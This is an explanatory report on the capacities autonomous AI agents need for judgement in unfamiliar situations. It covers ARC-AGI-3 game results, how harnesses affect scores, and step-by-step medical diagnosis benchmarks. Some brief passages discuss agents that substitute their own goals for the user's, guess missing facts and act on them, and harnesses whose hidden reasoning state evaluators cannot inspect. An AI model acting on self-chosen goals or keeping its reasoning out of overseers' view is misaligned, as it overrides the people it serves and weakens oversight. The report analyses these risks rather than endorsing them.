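# Cognitive Capabilities an Autonomous AI System Needs for Reliable Judgement in Novel Situations

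## What judgement requires when a situation is new

An autonomous AI system works towards a goal without a person directing each step. Its designers use training, instructions and fixed rules to prepare it for the situations they can foresee, but it will also meet situations they did not foresee, where its actions depend on its judgement. Judgement covers several separate abilities, and a system may have some and lack others.

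Suppose a driving system keeps its lane by finding the painted lines in a camera image, but its developers never trained it on snow. When snow covers the road, the system is still supposed to stay between the lines, but it can't see them, and its training doesn't determine whether it should follow the tracks of the car in front, slow down or stop. This example comes from *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, by Wray, Jones and Laird (2025). They argue that developers have to assume something about where a system will operate, because training budgets are finite and the situations it might meet are not. Those assumptions, written or unwritten, make up the system's design scope. For example, developers of a car for North American roads can reasonably train it to drive only on the right, which puts driving in Britain outside its design scope.

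### Agents, judgement and novelty

In older AI research, an agent was anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that this definition would include a thermostat. The term is now used more narrowly for an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal, usually a language model with tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes such agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results.

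The model needs a harness, which is the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model's context window is the limit on how much text it can attend to at once. When a long job outgrows that window, the harness can summarise the older text to make room, which is called compaction. If the summary omits a detail, the agent loses it unless another record exists. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can therefore behave quite differently.

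Judgement means choosing what to do when no available rule settles the matter and the evidence is incomplete. A car that reads a speed limit and obeys it is not exercising judgement. A situation is novel when it differs from what the system was trained or designed for in a way that affects what the system should do. Snow would be novel to a car trained only in clear weather, but a shopfront missing from its training images usually would not, because shopfronts seldom affect how a car should drive.

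Novelty comes in at least three kinds that call for different responses. One is a new combination of familiar parts. Wray and colleagues imagine a car trained where speed limits are typically below 100 miles per hour and then told to drive much faster. The car's sensors and categories still fit the scene, but the speeds are outside its experience. Machine-learning researchers call this "out of distribution" and have studied it far more than the other kinds. The agent can extend what it already does, with extra caution.

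Another kind is an unfamiliar mechanism, where something works in a way the agent has no model of. On the snowy road, the camera records what matters, but the system has no category for it. Wray and colleagues distinguish this from a harder case, a car near an active volcano whose sensors cannot tell lava from rock. That car will plan a route around lava as it would around stones. An agent might learn about snow from its own camera, but to detect lava it would need a better sensor or another observer. When the agent can see the new thing, *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) proposes that the agent describe it in terms of what it already knows. If an unknown object on the road looks like a pig, the car reacts as it would to a pig, then revises its response as it observes more.

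The goal itself can also be unclear, even when the environment is familiar. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes requests for a ride with no pickup location and orders for an item that is out of stock. The agent lacks a fact about what the person wants, and it may never find that fact by studying the environment more closely. A goal can also become unclear when it conflicts with another. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates invariant goals, which an agent must respect at all times, such as avoiding collisions, from transient goals, which it completes and sets aside, such as parking. When the agent can no longer achieve a transient goal without violating an invariant one, its instructions may not specify which takes priority. The three categories of Wray and colleagues leave out unclear goals, although an agent that tries to resolve one by experiment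 may do damage in the process.

### Seven capacities

Judgement in new situations draws on seven capacities.

- Adapting to the unfamiliar means working out how a new environment behaves and changing the plan to suit it, on the first encounter if necessary.
- Acting on incomplete evidence means deciding when to look further and when to stop, which turns on the value of information: how much a further piece of evidence should improve the decision, before one subtracts its cost.
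- Knowing how sure to be means having good calibration, a match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so that about 70% of the claims made with 70% confidence prove true.
- Noticing and ranking what matters means picking out the grave or urgent item among many, including one that nobody mentioned.
- Acting in time means choosing before the opportunity has passed, and taking longer where the situation allows it.
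- Reasoning consistently over long periods means keeping facts, commitments and goals straight through work that no single context window can hold.
- Recognising what is not one's own to decide means seeing when a choice belongs to a person and escalating it, that is, passing it to that person instead of taking it, above all before an irreversible action, whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost.

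This list draws on three lines of work, none of which covers all of it. Wray and colleagues set out eight requirements for an agent operating outside its design scope. It must survive where a single failure can be final, cope with changes it cannot reverse, handle long tasks with many objectives, and manage with a partial view of the world. It must also adapt to an open world, adapt as fast as the situation demands, persevere without rehearsal, and improve after a few exposures. They check existing methods against these requirements. Long deliberation fails when time is short. A drone that returns to base whenever it meets something strange abandons its mission, and will do the same next time. Some robots replan until a preset time limit and then fall back on a default, which comes close, but the limit is not adjusted to the urgency of the situation.

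Their own proposal borrows from the psychology of emotion. The agent would continually rate its situation on a few general dimensions, such as novelty, urgency and its own power to change things, and use the ratings to choose between a quick rule of thumb and slower thought. They had not built such a system when they wrote. The requirements are design goals based on earlier analyses and their own experience with agents, not on measurements.

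Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about demanding incidents. They identified 156 decision points, where more than one action was possible. In 127 of these, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and used the response they associated with it. Officers deliberately compared options in only 18. In the remaining 11, the situation was unfamiliar and the officer had to devise an option. Excluding one oil pumping station fire that lasted almost a week, officers made 116 of 134 decisions in under a minute.

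Recognition helped one officer even though he misread the fire. He aimed water at what looked like the seat of a house fire, but it did not have the effect he expected, and the house grew intensely hot and very quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. Other cases show the limits of experience. An officer rescuing a woman who hung from a highway overpass rejected two standard harnesses and chose a firefighter's ladder belt, all in less than a minute. The belt was too large, and she slipped through it, but a crew below caught her. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked. At the pumping station, the local officers had little experience to draw on, so they conferred for hours and eventually called in consultants.

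Klein and colleagues reconstructed these decisions from officers' recollections, often had to infer the options themselves, and studied how officers decided without grading whether they decided well. The study is therefore good evidence that speed and noticing mismatches matter, but weak evidence that fast recognition gives the right answer in a new situation. Klein later addressed that gap with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with clear feedback. In a new situation, the person lacks that practice. An expert may still be able to see that a case is anomalous, which Kahneman and Klein count as a mark of real expertise. They do not count confidence as one, because people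 can feel sure of a judgement with no skill behind it.

The third line of work is a survey. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research literature into 15 capacities under five headings: persistent state, goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring, interaction with the environment, and learning. Its list of capacities is more useful than its account of what current systems lack, because such accounts quickly go out of date.

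| Capacity | Wray and colleagues | Klein and colleagues | Akinrele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the unfamiliar | Adapt without rehearsal, then improve quickly | Constructing an option on the spot | Policy adaptation, continual learning |
| Acting on incomplete evidence | Cope with a partial view | Cutting an inspection short while a fire spreads | In part: when to consult a tool |
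| Knowing how sure to be | No separate requirement | Noticing that a scene does not fit | Uncertainty detection, self-monitoring |
| Noticing and ranking what matters | Handle many, sometimes conflicting, objectives | Switching from fighting a fire to rescue | No separate entry |
| Acting in time | React fast or slowly as needed | Most decisions in under a minute | No separate entry |
| Reasoning consistently over long periods | Handle long tasks | Not studied | Persistent memory, belief revision, goal persistence |
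| Recognising what is not one's own to decide | No requirement | Calling consultants to the pumping station | Nearest entry: abstention |

The lists disagree about more than what to include. Akinrele and colleagues include detecting unfamiliar inputs but not ranking, and detection cannot replace ranking. An agent can infer from surprise that its knowledge is incomplete, but not how bad the harm could be. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026), a paper on safety requirements for agents, builds this distinction into its method.

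A deeper disagreement concerns restraint. Wray and colleagues want an agent to persevere with its mission, and none of their eight requirements is to hand a decision to a person. *Bridging the Gap* (Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi, 2025) goes further by including initiative and the ability to form and abandon goals among its seven capacities, though it also calls for human oversight. All three researchers also co-wrote the 2026 taxonomy, which likewise includes goal formulation, so the two lists are not independent support for the idea. Initiative has some value, since an agent that only follows instructions will miss problems nobody mentioned. But when the goal is unclear, an agent that supplies its own has replaced the wishes of the person it works for. When other people bear the consequences, the required capabilities should include knowing when to hand a decision to a person.

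### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to trust

Reliability means doing acceptably every time, across repeated runs and changed conditions. An average can hide the lack of it. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts in a test. Two further figures describe what happens over repeated runs: pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and pass^k is the share solved in all k. With a single run they are equal. If the agent has a probability of 0.8 of solving each task, independently on each run, then over three runs

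pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.8)³ = 1 − 0.008 = 99.2%

pass^3 = 0.8³ = 51.2%

An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task scores 99.2% on pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, but only 51.2% on pass^3, the share solved all three times. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the other 20% scores 80% on both measures, because repetition changes nothing. For any agent with an average of 80%, pass^3 lies between 51.2% and 80%, and the average alone is not enough to determine where.

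Which agent is safer depends on the task. The erratic agent is useful when someone can check each result and a failed attempt does little harm, such as when writing code that can be tested. If an action is irreversible, only the first run counts, and the erratic agent may fail on any task. Retrying does not help the consistent agent, but its users can learn which tasks it fails on and give those to a person. In a novel situation, they have not yet had the chance to learn this. Consistency is also only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on the same task, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

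An average has other faults as a basis for trust. A misplaced comma and a deleted database each count as one error, and the average covers only the tasks in the test, which may be very unlike the unforeseen case. Bad judgement can even improve the average. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he made his own predictions come true by infecting them.

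### Having a capacity and using it

Kahneman and Klein also describe a puzzle that shows people can fail to use a capacity they have. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five, and adding the two prices quickly exposes the mistake. Yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did around 90% at some less selective ones. Nearly all of them could have done the sum. Kahneman and Klein write that people skip such checks sometimes because checking is hard and sometimes because they do not bother.

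An agent can fall short in the same way. It may answer correctly every time it is asked whether a ride request lacks a pickup location, yet guess an address and book the car when it gets that request in the middle of a busy job. The direct question tests whether the agent can notice the gap, but only a task in which nobody mentions the gap tests whether it will do so unprompted, and a person who delegates a decision depends on both. Sifakis would ask for more, since he thinks trust in an agent depends on how it uses its knowledge to reach a decision as well as on its behaviour. The physician's record supports him, because a count of correct predictions would have ranked that doctor among the best on the ward. His standard is harder to apply to a language model, because outsiders can inspect only part of its reasoning, but evaluators can still vary the conditions, leave out the hints and see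 whether the good behaviour continues.

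## Adapting to an unfamiliar environment: the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test AI agents. Players get no instructions, rules or description of what counts as winning, so they have to work these out by playing. François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation with Mike Knoop, proposed the first test in this series in 2019. The earlier tests were static puzzles in which the player inferred a rule from a few worked examples. In the new games, the player must also gather the evidence by pressing keys and watching what happens.

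*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 25 March 2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26%. By November, several models had scored above 97%. ARC Prize records every move, and often the model's reasoning, so the records show how agents fail in a new environment and how often.

### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games that show the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine the ideas from earlier ones.

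Designers made each game by hand. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic notions, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. The designers also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from each other. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

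ARC Prize scores players on how few actions they need. A preview in 2025 had shown why finishing a level was not enough: ARC Prize found that an agent could beat a few of the preview games by brute force, without reasoning. For each level an agent completes, the score is now

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. ARC Prize weights each level by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. An agent that completes four levels out of five therefore cannot score above 66.7% for the game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them.

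To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Most games had about ten players, who each tried the game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's number of actions, but found that a single lucky choice could determine that baseline.

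The human score of 100% in the launch announcement means that at least two people finished each game. On the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Using the same records, OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%. An agent that scores 100% has therefore done much better than an ordinary person.

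### From the first key press to a working theory

ARC Prize intends the games to measure exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The public game cd82 shows how these four abilities work together. It has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left of the screen.

The player first explores by pressing keys to see what they do. One key turns the container, and another pours or dips paint. To get further, the player needs a model of how these actions combine, which is that the direction the container faces determines which side gets the paint. Nobody has explained what the paint is for, so the player also has to find a goal, and may guess that the task is to reproduce the pattern in the corner. The plan is then to turn the container to match the pattern, apply the paint and compare the result. If the level ends, the player has the first evidence that this theory is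 right. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another apply paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0% on the game.

### Three ways to misread a game

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.18% and 0.43% on the full test. In the most common failure, also seen in cd82, the agent correctly saw what an action did but drew no general rule from it, or drew a false one. In another game, cn04, Opus found by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. It then pursued the wrong goal, making whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

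Agents also drew wrong analogies from their training data. They interpreted unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many other games, then used their actions to test rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding areas with colour. It interpreted a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball at bricks. Starting with an analogy is sensible, as with the unknown object on the road that looks like a pig, but these agents often kept their analogy after it no longer fit the game.

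The third failure is the hardest for a supervisor to notice, because it looks like success. In the game ka59, which begins with two characters and two target outlines, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but the mistake didn't matter on that level. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus instead extended its mistaken idea into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, since level 1 carries only 1/28 of the weight in a seven-level game. People found ka59 hard too, and five of the ten who tried it cleared one level or none.

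The two models had nearly the same score but different weaknesses. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to state the right one, but seldom committed to it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A supervisor would need to question Opus's early certainty and help GPT-5.5 choose an idea and test it.

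These findings rest partly on interpretation. ARC Prize used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the results. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize studied that model in separate runs designed to elicit explanations.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
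|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores moved little at first. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, which ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced along with a change to the standard prompt. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry notes from one turn to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with it, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. These gains are too large for the prompt change to explain much of them.

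*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between moves. With the second harness and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to use fewer actions even after AI systems could finish the games, but it found that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works.

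The comparison accounts for experience of the game but not computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which steps to take next. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote its ordered plan for the coloured parts as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another line matched each operation to the coordinates of the control that performed it. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

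In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what appeared on the screen. Opus 4.7 never made such a check in ka59, where the check could have shown that the click did not have the effect the model predicted.

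By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some smaller models remained far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games. A model can therefore be good at inferring a rule from examples but poor at finding one by acting.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that commercial models' scores still differed widely between harnesses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's harness but 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%. The competition is separate from these tests, and its entrants must open-source their solutions. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 prize, which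 is reserved for the first eligible agent to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

OpenAI had investigated the harness in July because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

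OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. The public games are easier than those in the official test, so 38.3% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%.

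The experiment also casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier explanation that GPT-5.5 drifted between theories because it had difficulty settling on one. Some of that drift may have been due to forgetting, although OpenAI ran its experiment on a later model. Forgetting is a poorer explanation for Opus 4.7's behavior in ka59, because Opus carried its false theory from one level to the next. A better memory could have preserved that error just as well.

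Chollet set conditions for testing a model with its own provider's harness, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. A good argument for allowing these settings is that ARC Prize never made its human players forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, where the model must decide for itself what to write down. It now reports results from the two harnesses separately because it considers them measures of different things.

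Constantin (2026) draws the stronger conclusion stated in the headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The best evidence for it is in ARC Prize's own data, where Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness and no extra reasoning effort, but 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

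But the harness deserves less credit than the headline suggests. OpenAI's harness supplies no strategy for the games and preserves only the model's own reasoning. With the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the difference between Sol and Astra must come largely from the models. By contrast, researchers at Duke University built a harness before the launch that does supply a strategy, designed with three public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it.

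The ability to discover a rule thus lies mainly in the model, while the harness determines how much of the discovery is kept for the next move. A deployed agent needs both. Astra scored 99.9% with its reasoning preserved, but a company that runs it in software that discards the reasoning should expect a score closer to 62.7%, or worse. At its low effort setting, Astra scored only 17.5% with the standard harness.

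The better harness makes oversight harder, because ARC Prize can read the notes that a model writes under standard conditions but cannot see the reasoning state that OpenAI's harness preserves. An agent can keep a readable memory and still do fairly well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an open model to test hypotheses with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder designed it for these benchmarks, so the score is weaker evidence of general adaptability, but a supervisor could open its files and see which rules it was relying on.

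### What an agent can learn where mistakes are harmless

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as a general intelligence. It describes the games as narrow, with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. In a deterministic game, an action always has the same effect in the same state, so one careful experiment can show how something works. Much of the world is less predictable. A medicine may help one patient and not the next, so an agent that drew a firm rule from one observation would often be wrong.

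The designer also fixes the goal of each game. Players have to discover it, but they get confirmation when the level ends. This is much easier than handling the ride request in *Gaia2*, where an agent cannot find the missing pickup location by experimenting with the booking system. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore strong evidence that an agent can learn an unfamiliar mechanism, but only weak evidence that it can handle an unclear goal.

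Mistakes in the games also harm nobody. Some games let the player undo a move, and the human testers could restart a level at any time. The technical paper argues that action efficiency also captures risk, since an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards. That is reasonable where all actions are about equally dangerous, but the scoring formula counts every action as one, whether it is harmless or disastrous, so an agent could halve its actions and still take the most harmful one. Pressing an unknown key to see what it does is the right way to start cd82, but the same experiment in a company's live payment system might send money that nobody can recover.

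It is also unclear how new the games were to the later models. The technical paper suggests that developers had probably trained earlier models on large numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not they intended to target the tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned it. To reduce this problem, ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but by September developers had had more than five months to study the format. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus called Astra impressive but said that nobody knew how robust its ability to model new environments was. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

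ARC Prize ran Astra with OpenAI's harness at six effort settings, and the scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. Although these were not repeated runs at one setting, their consistency makes it unlikely that the best score was a fluke. The scores cover games that people finish in minutes, not work that lasts for months.

This evidence supports letting a leading model, with its reasoning preserved, learn an unfamiliar program in a test copy where its actions affect nothing else and a clear signal shows whether it has succeeded. It does not support letting the model learn by experimenting on a live system, or act alone where its first mistake could be irreversible. Success in the test copy should not be enough to move the model to the live system, given how Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59. The people responsible can ask the model to state the rule it is using, then test it on a case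 where that rule and the most likely wrong rule produce different results.

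## Acting on incomplete evidence: diagnosis one test at a time

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent can find out what a key does by pressing it, which uses one action. Doctors also learn by testing, but a scan costs money, a biopsy can injure the patient, and a disease may get worse while they wait for a result. They have to decide which evidence is worth getting, then make a diagnosis without the rest. Medicine is a good place to study these decisions because hospital records show which tests doctors ordered, the results, and the final diagnosis.

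### Why a complete case summary makes the task easier

A medical exam question usually gives the symptoms, history, examination and test results together, then asks for the diagnosis. Most medical AI models also work this way, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Such a summary leaves the reader with much less to work out, because a doctor has already decided what to ask, ordered the tests that settled the case and stopped when the evidence was sufficient. If it includes the level of acetone in the patient's blood, for example, the reader learns that somebody suspected poisoning.

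*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests built on such summaries can overstate a model's competence and hide premature closure, settling on a diagnosis too early and not revising it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, measured how much difference the summary makes. They collected 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from the records of a Boston hospital and tested ten models on 400 of them. In one condition, the model saw only the patient's details and history on arrival. In another, it saw everything the treating team had recorded. In the condition closest to practice, it started with the arrival information, ordered examinations and tests one at a time at a stated price, and decided when to stop. An AI judge scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5. The share of the evidence's benefit that a model captured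 is

(step-by-step score − arrival-only score) ÷ (full-record score − arrival-only score)

A model that scores 2 with the information available on arrival, 4 with the full record and 3 when it orders its own tests has captured half of the gain from having the full record. Most of the ten models captured between two fifths and four fifths. Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-20b did about as well as the best models with the full record but lost most of that advantage when they had to choose their own tests, so a hospital that tested them only on complete records would have overrated both.

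### What a test is worth

A small example shows how to calculate the value of information. Suppose that a patient has a 20% chance of a disease. Treating someone who doesn't have it costs 10, on a scale that combines money and harm, and failing to treat someone who has it costs 100. Without a test, the expected losses are

treat: 0.8 × 10 = 8

do not treat: 0.2 × 100 = 20

The doctor should treat, at an expected loss of 8. Now suppose there is a test with 90% sensitivity, so it detects 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of people who don't. If the doctor treats only after a positive result, the expected loss is

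missed disease: 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2

needless treatment: 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8

total: 2.8

The test lowers the expected loss from 8 to 2.8, a reduction of 5.2. If its price, discomfort and risk add up to more than that, the doctor should treat without it. Delay can also outweigh the benefit. If waiting for the result adds a loss of 30 for each patient who has the disease, it raises the expected loss by 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is more than the test's 5.2 reduction.

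A test is useless if no result would change the decision, even if the test is free and instant. With these costs, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of disease is above about 9%. If the chance starts at 60%, a negative result lowers it only to 14%, so the doctor should treat anyway. If it starts at 1%, a positive result raises it only to 8%, so the doctor still should not treat. This test is useful only when the chance of disease is between about 1% and 47%.

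The same arithmetic shows when to stop testing. Starting from a 20% chance of disease, a positive result raises the chance to 69%. The doctor should then stop testing, because even a negative result on a second, independent test of the same kind would only bring the chance back to 20%, where the doctor should still treat. A negative first result lowers the chance to 2.7%. A second test is then worth about 1.5, because a positive result would reverse the decision, so the doctor should test again if the test costs less than that. A rule of stopping at a fixed level of certainty, such as 90%, would get both cases wrong, because the doctor would keep testing when 69% sure of the disease and stop when 97% sure of its absence.

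Researchers have built diagnostic programs on this kind of reasoning since the 1960s. Nori and colleagues recount that the programs reached expert level in a few fields but did not spread widely, because experts had to supply the probabilities linking each finding to each disease. A language model doesn't need experts to supply these probabilities, which makes it easier to use but harder to check.

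### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI turned 304 consecutive cases, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The journal selects these cases for difficulty and teaching value. Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, which antimicrobial drugs had not relieved. The diagnostician, human or AI, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

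The gatekeeper is a language model that has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. In early trials, it replied "Not Available" when someone requested a test that the published case did not mention, which revealed that the original doctors had not ordered it. The gatekeeper now invents a result for such tests that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

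A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient would receive largely the same treatment. The estimated cost is $300 for each visit plus the price of each test, taken from a 2023 list published by a large US health system. A visit can include any number of questions and ends when the diagnostician orders a test. Price also serves as a rough stand-in for discomfort and delay.

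Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator or MAI-DxO, is a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading possibilities.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
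- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then asks a question, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, commits to a diagnosis. One version also tracks spending against a budget and can cancel a test after seeing the price. The ensemble version runs several panels independently and has another panel choose among their answers.

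| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap. The best physician got 41% right.

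MAI-DxO improved o3's accuracy only slightly but greatly reduced testing. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxin in the hospital in the first round. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795. Nori and colleagues concluded that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable given its current suspicions, without comparing how much each test would reduce uncertainty per dollar.

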